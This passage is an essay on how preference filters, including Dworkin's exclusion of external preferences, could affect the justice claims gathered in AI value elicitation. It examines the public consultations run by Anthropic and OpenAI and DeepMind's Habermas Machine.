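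Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, defends a version of deliberative democracy against Young's objections and raises challenges to activism in return. If an activist makes a demand without giving reasons, her opponents have no way to show that it is mistaken. If she also talks mostly to allies, she has no good way to find out for herself. Protesters may be wrongly confident that they have thought for themselves, as Cohen's students were.

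The political scientist Archon Fung proposed, as a compromise, that activists should first try persuasion and assume good faith. If the other side refuses to deliberate, they should apply pressure in proportion to that refusal. This seems sensible for activists who can get a hearing. Young didn't want to choose between the two characters. Drake (2007), in *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*, quotes her as saying that we should affirm both activities "while recognizing the tension between them".

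Young's argument allows slogans to be examined before they go into an alignment target, and the interviewer in Moral Graph Elicitation is right to respond to a slogan with a question. But the first question should be what the speaker is demanding and from whom, since a protest is meant to communicate this. The interviewer can ask about the speaker's personal values afterwards.

### Telling a borrowed position from a conviction

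Asking people for reasons exposes those who know only the slogan, but it is less good at exposing those who follow their party, since Cohen's students readily found reasons for whichever position their party took. Questions about cases the party hasn't addressed should work better. An interviewer could ask someone who opposes the 18-month limit whether she would also oppose it for a father who keeps turning down jobs, and who should pay for the extra months. Her answers needn't be perfectly consistent, but a person who has thought about welfare will usually be able to give some.

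The interviewer can then give her the best argument against her view and the facts about the policy's effects. If she changes her mind for a relevant reason, her view didn't rest on party loyalty alone. If she doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because moral conviction and party loyalty can both keep people from changing their minds. The interviewer can help distinguish them by noting whether she answers the argument or only points out who makes it.

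Changing the party label is the most direct test, because it doesn't depend on people knowing why they believe something. Cohen's experiments varied the label between groups, so they show how much the average answer depended on it but can't identify which students borrowed their position. To identify them, researchers would have to test the same person more than once. They could ask her to judge several welfare policies without labels and, some weeks later, similar policies with labels that favour the other side. The gap would make it harder for her to repeat her earlier answers from memory and would also show whether her view lasts. Luttrell and Togans (2020) describe opinions based on moral values as especially rigid, so a moral conviction should last.

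Researchers should use several policies because a single answer may change by chance. They can avoid inventing party positions by choosing policies that politicians from both parties have supported and telling the participant about only one party's supporters at a time.

If a respondent prefers generous welfare policies whichever party supports them, that is good evidence that her position is her own, even if she first heard it from her party. People can likewise make a conviction their own after learning it from their parents. The interviewer should then keep her claim about what the state owes poor families in the record. If her preference changes with the party label, the interviewer has reason to set aside her position on those policies, but should still ask what she thinks the state owes people who depend on welfare, whatever the policy.

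## Dworkin's swimming pool: leaving out preferences about other people

A person's own convictions can be about what other people should have or do. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that such convictions should sometimes not count, however sincerely people hold them. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he examined a version of utilitarianism that tells governments to choose the policy that best satisfies people's preferences overall. He thought this was fair only if governments ignored what people want for others.

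Dworkin's argument could support the filters used in AI value elicitation. But he never relied on counting preferences to decide what is just, so designers who borrow only his filter need another way to protect rights.

### Personal and external preferences

Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which concern the goods and opportunities that go to others. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the law professor Howard Chang (2000) quotes Dworkin's example of a state law school that excludes Black applicants. A white applicant may support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises Black people, which is an external one. Some external preferences are moralistic, like the wish to ban contraception. Others are friendly, like that of a white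 man who bears Black people no ill will but takes more pleasure in the success of other whites.

Dworkin thought utilitarianism was appealing because it treats everyone's wishes equally. External preferences undermine that equality, because a person's chance of getting what he wants then depends partly on how much others respect or like him. It is fair that the Black applicant has to compete with white applicants who want the same places, but the contempt of people who never wanted to study law also reduces his chances.

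Without a filter, the preferences of a large enough majority can outweigh almost any harm. Chang discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that expelling ten people would take 100 units of satisfaction from each of them and give one unit to each member of the majority. Expulsion produces a net gain in satisfaction once the majority has more than 1,000 members. Counting prejudice at a tenth of its strength only raises the threshold to 10,000, which is why Chang wants to exclude it completely.

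The philosopher R.M. Hare dismissed such cases as too fanciful to test a moral theory, arguing that real people's hatred is never intense enough to outweigh the suffering. Chang replies that weaker hatred can still outweigh it if enough people share it. He adds that prejudice could realistically change the outcome in closer cases, such as a decision about racial segregation or immigration.

### A pool or a theatre

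Dworkin also applied the argument to preferences that favor other people. In his example, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who don't swim back the pool because they admire athletes.

Suppose the town has 100 residents with one vote each. Forty want the pool for themselves, 45 want the theatre for themselves, and 15 back the pool for the swimmers' sake. The pool wins 55 to 45 if we count every vote, but the theatre wins 45 to 40 if we leave out external preferences. The second count seems fairer if we think swimmers shouldn't get their pool just because they are popular.

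Suppose instead that the 15 back the pool because the town's disabled children have nowhere to exercise, and they believe the town owes these children the same chance to exercise as other children. The preference is still about what other people should have, so the filter removes it and the theatre again wins by 45 to 40. The result would be the same if the 15 backed the pool to spite the immigrants who would run the theatre, so the filter can't separate prejudice from justice.

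The 40 still include the disabled children who want to swim. But the count gives a girl who can exercise only in water the same weight as a man who would like a swim before work. If the count also measured how strongly people want things, it might give her more weight, but it would still leave out what the town owes her.

In the law school example, the filter can even favour segregation. It keeps the preference of a white applicant who supports segregation because segregation improves his chances of admission. A white classmate who opposes segregation because Black applicants deserve a fair chance has an external preference, so the filter removes it. Dworkin did not think this made segregation acceptable, but he had to appeal to rights to rule it out.

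### Hart's objection and Dworkin's reply

Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of double counting, because a swimmer benefits from both her own preference and her neighbour's. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart rejected this in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979; reprinted in Nino's *Rights*, 1992). He argued that the swimmer and her neighbour each count once, and that ignoring the neighbour would be "undercounting". For Hart, double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one.

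Hart is right about the arithmetic. The first count in the pool example has 100 votes from 100 people, while the second has 85 votes and gives 15 people no say.

Hart also gave the example of England's legalisation of homosexual relationships between men in 1967, when the support of liberal heterosexuals may have tipped the balance. They wanted a freedom for others, and Hart saw nothing unfair in counting their preferences. Dworkin's filter would probably have led to the same reform, because it would also have removed the opponents' disapproval, which was an external preference too, and left the preferences of the men who wanted the freedom for themselves.

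The filter weakens claims about distribution much more than claims about freedom. People who oppose another person's freedom often do so only out of disapproval, which the filter removes, but people who oppose a public expense want to keep their own money, which is a personal preference and still counts. After Dworkin discussed a law school's separate admissions process for minority applicants in The New York Review of Books, the lawyer Michael Winger objected in a letter that arguments for welfare programmes must depend on external preferences. This goes a little too far, since people who need welfare want it for themselves. But they are often a minority, and the filter removes the support of other people who think the state owes it to them.

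Hart's deeper objection is that a racist preference is wrong because of its content, not because it concerns other people. He also denied that losing a vote to other people's external preferences means being treated as an inferior. The message to the losers may be only that "you and your supporters are too few", and in a working democracy they can try to persuade others and win next time. He admitted that prejudice can deprive a minority of that chance.

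Dworkin answered in *A Matter of Principle* (1985), which Chang quotes. He said he had used the phrase "double counting" only to summarise his argument. The argument concerns a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences fulfilled and Jews fewer, because of who they are. Utilitarianism holds that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so a utilitarian has to regard the Nazi's view as false. Dworkin argues that she can't treat the Nazi's view as one more preference to satisfy, like a taste for swimming, because it is a rival theory of how to weigh preferences.

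Chang thinks this reasoning excludes too much, because it would also rule out the preferences of people who accept John Rawls's theory of justice, which also rivals utilitarianism. The 15 residents who think that disabled children have a claim regardless of the totals would lose their votes for the same reason as the Nazi. Chang also doubts that counting such views is strictly a contradiction, because a utilitarian can try to talk people out of a political theory and still give weight to their wish to see it carried out.

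Still, Dworkin's reply contains a good reason for keeping justice claims out of a count of preferences. As Chang notes, a utilitarian who counts political beliefs becomes a kind of pollster, whose policy depends on which beliefs are popular. If only one resident thought that the town owed disabled children a place to exercise, she might still be right. The town therefore has a reason to assess her claim separately from the count, but no excuse for ignoring it.

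### Filters for malice

The economist John Harsanyi, whose work Chang also discusses, filtered preferences by their content or motive too. He distinguished personal preferences from moral ones and used only the personal ones to work out what is best for society. Unlike Dworkin, he counted concern for family, friends and even strangers as personal. He then excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another.

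In the town, this filter keeps the 15 votes if they come from affection for the children, and the pool wins by 55 to 45. If they come from spite, the filter removes them and the theatre wins by 45 to 40. If the 15 think that the town owes the children access, their preference is probably a moral one in Harsanyi's sense, so the filter removes it and the theatre wins again. Harsanyi's filter therefore separates kindness from malice, but it still excludes the claim of justice. He later accepted Dworkin's exclusion of all external preferences, which would also remove the votes cast out of affection.

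Harsanyi also wanted to correct preferences that rest on factual mistakes, careless reasoning or passing emotion, much as an interviewer might hope to get past a slogan to what a person really thinks. This is a good reason to question people about their preferences, but it applies equally to what they want for themselves and what they demand on behalf of others.

The political theorist Robert Goodin starts from the same problem in *Laundering preferences* (2010, first published in 1986). Theories based only on how much satisfaction people get can't distinguish between the satisfaction a starving person gets from food and the satisfaction he gets from sadism. Goodin proposes "input filters", which exclude certain kinds of preference. He thought the reasons for a filter could come from the decision procedure itself, since choosing to add up people's preferences already affects which ones we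 can count.

If a town counts everyone's wishes because it respects everyone equally, Goodin's approach gives it a reason to reject contempt for some residents, but no obvious reason to reject the claim about disabled children, which appeals to the same equal respect. Edwin Baker, whom Chang also discusses, proposed a very similar rule in 1978, under which external preferences may count unless they deny people's equal worth. Such a filter would keep the claim about disabled children and reject a demand for white supremacy, which Moral Graph Elicitation instead translates.

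Baker's rule is hard to apply to moral views that are intolerant but don't rank people. Chang cites the legal scholar Larry Alexander's example of someone who thinks that only heterosexual relationships are moral but doesn't consider anyone to be worth less. Someone has to decide whether this view denies equal respect, and people who hold it will often disagree with the decision.

Chang's own proposal avoids some of these judgments by keeping Dworkin's distinction in a milder form. He would count moral beliefs only as far as they shape what people want for themselves. An environmentalist's satisfaction in recycling would count, but not her wish that her neighbours recycle. Like a values card, this respects how she wants to live but narrows her conviction. If she thinks that factories owe the town clean air, only her own enjoyment of the air would count.

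### Rights outside the count

Dworkin could leave justice out of the count because citizens would still vote with all their convictions, including those about justice. He thought a democracy had no practical way to separate external preferences from the rest of a vote, so he relied on rights to protect some liberties from the result. Free speech and the choice of sexual partners need this protection because prejudice is likely to influence votes about them. Dworkin saw no such danger in a law limiting the working day to ten hours, so he recognised no right to work longer.

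In *Taking Rights Seriously*, Dworkin held that a person has a political right to something if giving it to her counts in favour of a decision, even if the decision serves no other political aim and sets some other aim back. He distinguished rights against the state, such as a right to minimum housing (if people have one), from rights against fellow citizens, such as a right to damages for a broken contract.

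If disabled children have a right to a place to exercise, the town must respect it whether the theatre wins by 45 to 40 or by 99 to 1. The town could still build the theatre and pay for the children to use a pool in the next town. The vote would then decide only between ways of spending money that respect the right, and leaving the 15 residents out would do much less harm. Those residents could also have taken the children's case to court or campaigned for it, since Dworkin's argument limits what can justify a policy and doesn't remove anyone's convictions from public debate.

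This protection depends on which rights are on the list, and the argument from external preferences makes a poor list by itself. Hart pointed out that a right based on the danger of prejudice would disappear as a society became more tolerant. The argument also doesn't protect against a tyrant who doesn't justify his laws by votes or the general welfare. Dworkin called it only one possible ground for rights, so a right to accessible sport or to housing could rest on a different argument, but someone would have to make that argument and get it accepted.

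Hart thought that some liberties need protection even from a perfectly filtered count of preferences. People may want to suppress free speech because it threatens their prosperity or security, and these are personal preferences. In his view, a count that includes only personal preferences can still have "grossly inegalitarian results". The case for rights must therefore rest on the importance of what they protect, not merely on the chance that prejudice will distort a vote.

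A chatbot interviewer can ask people for their reasons, which a ballot does not record. It might therefore separate personal from external preferences well enough to make Dworkin's filter practicable. That would weaken his practical reason for needing rights, but rights would still be needed for Hart's reason.

### Who would settle justice for an AI system

An alignment target made only from filtered interviews contains nothing equivalent to Dworkin's rights. Designers who use his argument to defend their filter therefore have to say which institution will consider the claims the filter removes, and that institution's decisions must take priority when they conflict with the elicited values. Economists who drop protest answers also rely on another institution, since a government still has to decide who will pay.

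The law is the most obvious candidate. If a court rules that disabled children have a right of access, a company whose AI system allocates hours at the pool has to comply, whatever values its interviews produced. Legislators answer to voters, and people can sue when someone violates their rights. But the law leaves open most of what a chatbot might say to a landlord or a councillor, and it differs between countries where people use the same model. It also doesn't help people who object to the law itself, such as those who want a ban on winter evictions.

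Developers could instead fix certain rights in advance. For example, a rule that the model must not help anyone exclude disabled people from public places could outrank every value that participants supply later. This is quick, and it would protect minorities from the outcome of the interviews. But if the company's staff write the list of rights, they make the most important decisions themselves, and asking the public was meant to reduce that power. Taking the list from human rights treaties would limit their discretion, but they would still have to interpret it when a right to access conflicts with another right or with a small budget.

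A separate public procedure would give the removed claims a better hearing. Whenever a participant says what somebody owes somebody else, the interviewer could record the claim in her words and pass it to a panel of citizens chosen by lot. The panel could hear from families of disabled children and from residents who would have to pay, decide what the model should treat as a right, and publish its reasons. The participant would then know what had happened to her claim, even if the panel rejected it.

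A panel can be as prejudiced as the population it comes from, so minorities would need somewhere to appeal. An appeal body would raise a difficulty that Dworkin acknowledged about courts. If judges decide questions of political morality, people may object that they cheat the majority of its right to decide for itself. But if the majority decides, it judges claims made against itself. The objection to judges would apply even more strongly to an appeal body for AI systems, because courts at least belong to a constitution that citizens can amend.

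A reasonable division would let legislatures decide whatever they are willing to decide, and leave the rest to the panel and the appeal body until a legislature acts. The developer should supply information about what its model can do, but should not choose the members of either body. Otherwise the developer would decide which claims of justice to filter out of its interviews and also which of those claims its model must respect anyway.

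## Public consultations by Anthropic and OpenAI: political statements admitted, then outvoted or declined

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people how AI models should behave. Neither company used an interviewer who looked for a personal value beneath a political position, so any missing justice claims must have been lost in some other way. In Anthropic's consultation, participants could propose a political rule in their own words and have others vote on it.

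### How Anthropic's participants proposed rules

Anthropic trains its models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle from a written list called a constitution. Anthropic's employees had written Claude's constitution. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that runs public consultations about AI, asked the public to help write another one. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

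They recruited 1,002 American adults, a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't balance the sample by race with the survey company's tools, which is a weakness when people vote on rules about racial injustice. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this condition had produced a lot of nonsense.

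Participants used a modified version of the voting platform Pol.is. They voted "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on statements, and after 30 votes they could add their own. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person, although the paper gives an average of 34.

The organisers began with 21 seed statements to show participants what a suitable rule looked like. They adapted seven from Anthropic's constitution and wrote the others to cover a range of views. All 21 say what "the AI" should or shouldn't do. A participant who thought landlords must not evict families in winter would have had to rewrite that view as a rule for a chatbot.

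The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of the original number, before the organisers counted agreement. Removing many of the others probably lost nothing of value, and where they could, the moderators rewrote statements instead of deleting them.

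But moderation also removed some political demands. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the post that announced the results in October 2023, gives an example that begins "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record". This is a claim about who may use a new technology, and only the company could act on it. A demand that Anthropic pay the writers whose books it used for training would presumably have been off topic too. The organisers had a practical reason to exclude such demands, since a constitution can change only how a model answers. Still, the exclusion kept participants from making demands on the company itself.

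### The agreement threshold

Pol.is places participants who voted alike close together on a map and looks for clusters, which it treats as opinion groups. In this consultation it found two, one of 708 people and one of 386. These figures add up to more than 1,002, apparently because they include participants whom the researchers later removed as invalid.

For each statement, Huang and colleagues estimated how likely a random member of each group was to vote "Agree", and multiplied the two probabilities:

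> Score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

They call this score group-aware consensus. It runs from 0 to 1, and a statement needed about 0.723 to enter the constitution. A "Pass" lowers the score as much as a "Disagree", because only agreement counts. The percentages in the following examples are invented, but the group sizes are real.

| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants agree | Score | Result |
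|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.740 | Included |
| 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.706 | Dropped |
| 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.665 | Dropped |

A simple majority vote would have accepted all three statements in the table, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is imprecise when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues chose the score to help protect against the tyranny of the majority, and it gives each opinion group something close to a veto.

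However, it protects only groups that show up as clusters in the votes. Tenants and disabled people probably belonged to both clusters, so they had no veto of their own. Their claims could succeed only if around 85% of both clusters agreed, including people the claims were against.

Huang and colleagues based the cut-off on the length of Anthropic's constitution, not on a level of agreement judged to be sufficient. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas as well, because they thought training was more likely to work with a constitution of similar length. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the statements missed the cut-off, some of them narrowly. Because the number of places was limited, a demand for redress could be left out if other ideas, such as that an AI should be friendly and creative, scored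 higher.

### What happened to the political statements

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists all 75 principles the process produced. The seed statements are the easiest to trace. Huang and colleagues had tagged three of them as concerning rights or respect and eight others as potentially controversial.

| Seed statement, shortened | Tag | In the final constitution? |
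|---|---|---|
| Respect the rights to freedom, equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination | Rights | Yes |
| Act on values of universal human equality | Rights | Yes, merged with a similar statement |
| Do not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | Rights | Yes |
| Never endorse conspiracy theories | Controversial | Yes, in a weaker form |
| Prioritise the needs of marginalised communities | Controversial | No |
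| Rectify historical injustices and systemic biases | Controversial | No |
| Protect free speech, even if it is offensive | Controversial | No |
| Put the common good above individual preferences or rights | Controversial | No |
| Put individual liberty above collective welfare | Controversial | No |
| Support democracy | Controversial | No |
| Respect non-Western perspectives | Controversial | No |

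Huang and colleagues explain that the statements about the common good and individual liberty were left out because they conflicted and neither had enough support across the two groups. The other five presumably scored too low as well, since the researchers selected statements by score and these five don't appear among the ones they merged.

Participants voted down demands from both sides of politics. Besides the statements about marginalised communities and historical injustices, they rejected one saying that AI should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Anthropic lists this statement among those with low overall agreement.

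The result still isn't neutral, because under the constitution the model should encourage acceptance of people of different races, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds. Someone who opposes DEI may see this as exactly the kind of training she objected to, and people who want redress may reply that acceptance does nothing to repair the harm done to them.

The justice claims that survived are mostly very general. Nearly everyone supports fair treatment, but people disagree about whether it requires making up for past wrongs. The constitution doesn't settle this, and Huang and colleagues say they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model. If a user asks about reparations for slavery, the answer will depend on how the model interprets "fair treatment", which the participants had no say in.

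One more specific claim, that AI should be accessible to disabled people, did pass the threshold. Participants submitted three versions of it, and no principle in Anthropic's own constitution closely matches it. So a claim on behalf of a minority can pass, though it probably helped that accepting this one required the other participants to give up very little.

The researchers weakened the claim "AI should be accessible for people with disabilities" when they reworded it for training. It became part of an instruction to choose the most accessible response, which doesn't help a blind user who can't operate the app. They reworded the whole constitution in this way because the training method needs principles that compare answers. For example, a statement that the AI must never do something became a preference for the answer that does it least.

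The public constitution contains less about distribution than the one Anthropic's employees wrote. The employees' version includes respect for rights to an adequate standard of living, education and healthcare, as well as property rights. None of these appear in the public version. Voters may not be responsible for the omission, because no seed statement raised the subject and perhaps no participant did either. But it shows that asking the public doesn't automatically bring in more claims about who should get what.

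### Was the demand for redress unclear?

Klingefjord and colleagues criticise six supposed shared values that come from this consultation. One is the statement demanding redress for historical injustices, but the public record doesn't show that participants shared it. The organisers wrote it, and it isn't in the final constitution. Most participants may still have agreed with it, since a statement could fail with 86% support. The list also includes "The AI should not give advice", which Anthropic names as a statement that failed for low overall agreement. Of the six, only the statement asking the AI to remain unbiased and state only proven facts clearly reached the constitution.

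Their main criticism, that such comments mix policies, goals and vague aspirations, doesn't depend on this mistake. They add that a vote for a comment doesn't show which value the voter holds. Both points are partly true of the demand for redress, which is that the AI should "rectify historical injustices and systemic biases in its decision-making algorithms". It is unclear what a chatbot's decision-making algorithms are, and the sentence combines two demands. Many opponents of affirmative action would agree that software for ranking job applicants shouldn't be biased against Black people, but fewer would agree that it should give Black applicants an advantage to make up for past discrimination. A single vote on the comment doesn't show whether the voter supports both demands or only one.

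Vagueness can't be the main reason the demand for redress failed, though, because the constitution includes far vaguer statements. It tells the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable". These probably did well because they were vague enough for everyone to read their own views into them.

A clearer demand might be that an AI system ranking applications for home repair grants should favour districts where banks once refused to lend because Black people lived there. This leaves little doubt about who would get what. It would probably receive fewer votes, because the disagreement is about what people are owed and clearer wording makes it more visible.

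Moral Graph Elicitation would clarify a different part of the statement, namely what the participant notices. A values card might list "SIGNS that past discrimination still holds a district back", but that leaves out her claim that these districts should get more of the money.

### How the trained model answered

Huang and colleagues tested the public constitution in 2023 by training two small models, one on it and one on Anthropic's constitution. The training was otherwise identical. The models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

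The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when the given information can't answer a question. The improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the principle about accessibility. But BBQ doesn't measure whether a model recognises claims to redress, so a model can avoid stereotypes about poor people without addressing what others owe them.

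A second test, OpinionQA, compares a model's survey answers with those of different groups of Americans. Anthropic reports that both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives. The public constitution didn't measurably change this balance, even though it came from a representative sample, but it made the model 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, probably due to the principles about being unbiased.

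The model did take a position on at least one public question. When the researchers asked whether dogfights to the death should be banned, it replied that they absolutely should, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution declined to advise. It was less willing to judge an everyday question of fairness. When a user complained about a shopper with twenty items in the quick checkout line, it replied, "Let's give each other the benefit of the doubt". Huang and colleagues present this as a positive way to reframe a contentious matter. The advice is kind, but people waiting with only a few items might feel that it ignores their complaint.

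### OpenAI's consultation on the Model Spec

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI compared its Model Spec, the public document setting out how it wants its models to behave, with the views of about 1,000 people. They lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and others in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. All of them had to read English, which OpenAI acknowledges made the sample less representative.

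The participants reviewed answers instead of proposing rules. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI selected because people might reasonably disagree about how a model should respond. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices, in their native language if they wished. They also scored criteria that OpenAI wrote and added their own.

A participant could make a justice claim when explaining her ranking. For example, she might give the lowest rank to an answer that helps a landlord draft an eviction notice, and write that nobody should put a family out in winter. The ranking itself would record only that she disliked the answer, and someone would still have to turn the claim in her explanation into a rule for the model.

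OpenAI looked for such rules where participants disagreed with the Model Spec. It had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and this ranking matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how closely the Model Spec matches participants' views, because OpenAI had previously trained the reasoning model on human preference data.

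The company then tried two ways of drafting changes. In one, a reasoning model used the disagreements to propose changes that would bring the document closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the model missed, for example that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

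OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. In this respect its method is weaker than Moral Graph Elicitation, where participants at least see and edit their own card. OpenAI also focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreements for future research, so a contested claim could be dropped here too, before anyone at the company considered adopting it.

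### What OpenAI adopted and declined

OpenAI reviewed the remaining proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the report, gives the wording of one change. The text used to allow "general persuasive political content" and now allows political content written for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The change helps people with political convictions by making clear that they can ask for, for example, an essay arguing that the state should ban winter evictions.

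According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. Many participants wanted the model to write more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals. A large share also wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed more research and better safeguards first.

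Neither proposal is about fair shares or redress. Some participants may have thought adults are entitled to these freedoms, and others may just have wanted the service. The consultation shows that OpenAI can reject a proposal with wide public support, but not that it rejected a claim about distribution.

The refusal to tailor political content was probably right, because mass targeting would mostly help whoever had the most data and money. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also prohibits individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews them first. Someone judging one persuasive message can't see what millions of them could do to an election. The refusal does make things harder for people with a grievance, who often need to address a particular group. For example, a union might want a leaflet written for nurses who work nights.

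The way the company reached this decision is more troubling. OpenAI explains that it asked people what they preferred for particular prompts, which didn't require them to think about effects on society. Participants therefore judged only how a model should answer one user, and OpenAI's staff weighed the wider effects afterwards. OpenAI could have explained the danger of mass targeting to the participants and asked them again. If they had changed their minds, the company wouldn't have needed to overrule them.

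The structure of the Model Spec further limits public influence. It ranks instructions in a hierarchy, and OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes at higher levels, especially the platform level, where rules override what developers and users want. A justice claim is meant to hold even for people who reject it, so it would often need to be a platform-level rule. For instance, a ban on helping landlords exclude disabled tenants would achieve little if a landlord could switch it off. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that could best protect people from one another.

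OpenAI has good reasons to be careful with these rules, since a mistake would affect every user and OpenAI, unlike survey participants, answers for its products. But its report opens by stating that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, while an internal review leaves the final decision with OpenAI. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in collective alignment to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. That would require giving the public some influence over the top of the hierarchy as well.

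### What an outsider can check

Both companies published data from their consultations, so outsiders can trace many of the losses.

| Step | How a claim can be lost | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation for Anthropic | Exclusion | The moderation rules, and the data before and after processing |
| Agreement threshold | Outvoting | Votes, scores and the effect of another cut-off |
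| Rewording for training | Translation | The original statements and the final principles |
| OpenAI's choice of prompts | Narrowing | The prompts, but not all the subjects OpenAI passed over |
| Inferring changes to the Model Spec | Translation | Participants' answers and the resulting proposals |
| OpenAI's internal review | Exclusion | Outcomes and stated reasons, but not how staff weighed them |

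Outvoting is the easiest loss to check, because anyone can look up the votes on the demand for redress and work out whether a lower cut-off would have included it. It is harder to find out whether the people the demand was meant to help supported it, because Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the votes by demographic group. They had concerns about privacy and didn't want to claim to speak for any group.

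A score also doesn't show why people disagreed with a statement. If a statement about marginalised communities fails, its supporters learn only that too few people agreed. Participants in Anthropic's consultation voted on one another's statements without discussing them, and Huang and colleagues suggest adding discussion in future.

When OpenAI declines a proposal, it gives a reason that people can dispute. They might argue that the risk of political targeting is exaggerated, or that limiting the number of messages would be enough. But they can't check whether that risk decided the matter, because the review also gave unknown weight to practical constraints and product changes already under way.

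Anthropic kept similar discretion over its own consultation. The instructions told participants that the company would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", and the researchers trained a model on them. But when Anthropic announced the results, Claude still relied on the constitution that employees had curated, and the company could decide whether to replace any of it with the public's principles.

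## The Habermas Machine: collecting policy opinions directly

Researchers at Google DeepMind asked people directly what the government should do, whereas the people Anthropic and OpenAI consulted had to express their political views as rules for a chatbot or as rankings of its answers. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes DeepMind's system, the Habermas Machine, which takes written opinions on public policy and drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

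Someone who thinks landlords must not evict families in winter can write exactly that. The software processes the opinion as a claim about landlords, and nobody in this process looks for a personal value behind it.

### From five opinions to one statement

A typical group had five members, who never talked to one another. Each member had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as "should we lower the voting age to 16?" The average opinion was 65 words long, and participants usually gave reasons as well as a position.

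A language model then drafts 16 candidate statements from these opinions. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on that person's opinion. The software combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, an election rule that compares candidates in pairs and prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The software repeats this process to produce several statements, which the participants then rank themselves.

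Each participant then privately criticises the winning statement. The first model drafts revisions that take the critiques into account, and the participants rank these too. Finally, they choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

The election rule affects whether justice claims survive. Suppose three of five participants want a ban on winter evictions and two oppose it. The drafts propose an outright ban, a ban with compensation for landlords, and a request that landlords be considerate. If the three supporters rank the drafts in that order and the two opponents rank them in reverse, the outright ban beats each rival by 3 to 2. With only two supporters, it would lose. A majority's claim can therefore win without being softened, whereas Anthropic's agreement threshold would have dropped it.

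An earlier version of the system added up predicted agreement scores instead of rankings. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

> W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the n participants' predicted agreement scores, and α, which can't equal 1 in this version of the formula, sets how strongly the rule penalises inequality between those scores. Suppose one draft would score 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and another 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. When α is zero, the formula gives the average, and the first draft wins by 5.8 to 4.8. As α grows, the lowest score comes to decide the result, and the second draft wins because its lowest score is 4 and the first draft's is 1.

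Bakker and colleagues call this second rule Rawlsian, but it protects whoever likes the draft least, while Rawls's difference principle protects the people who are worst off in society. In a dispute about rent, the person who likes the draft least may well be the landlord. In their experiments, the choice of rule did not reliably change average or lowest agreement.

### What the experiments found

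The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received some training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers controlled for length.

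The critiques helped. In the three main groups of participants, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether they preferred it just because they had put work into it, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, one of which never received the critiques. People ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that didn't.

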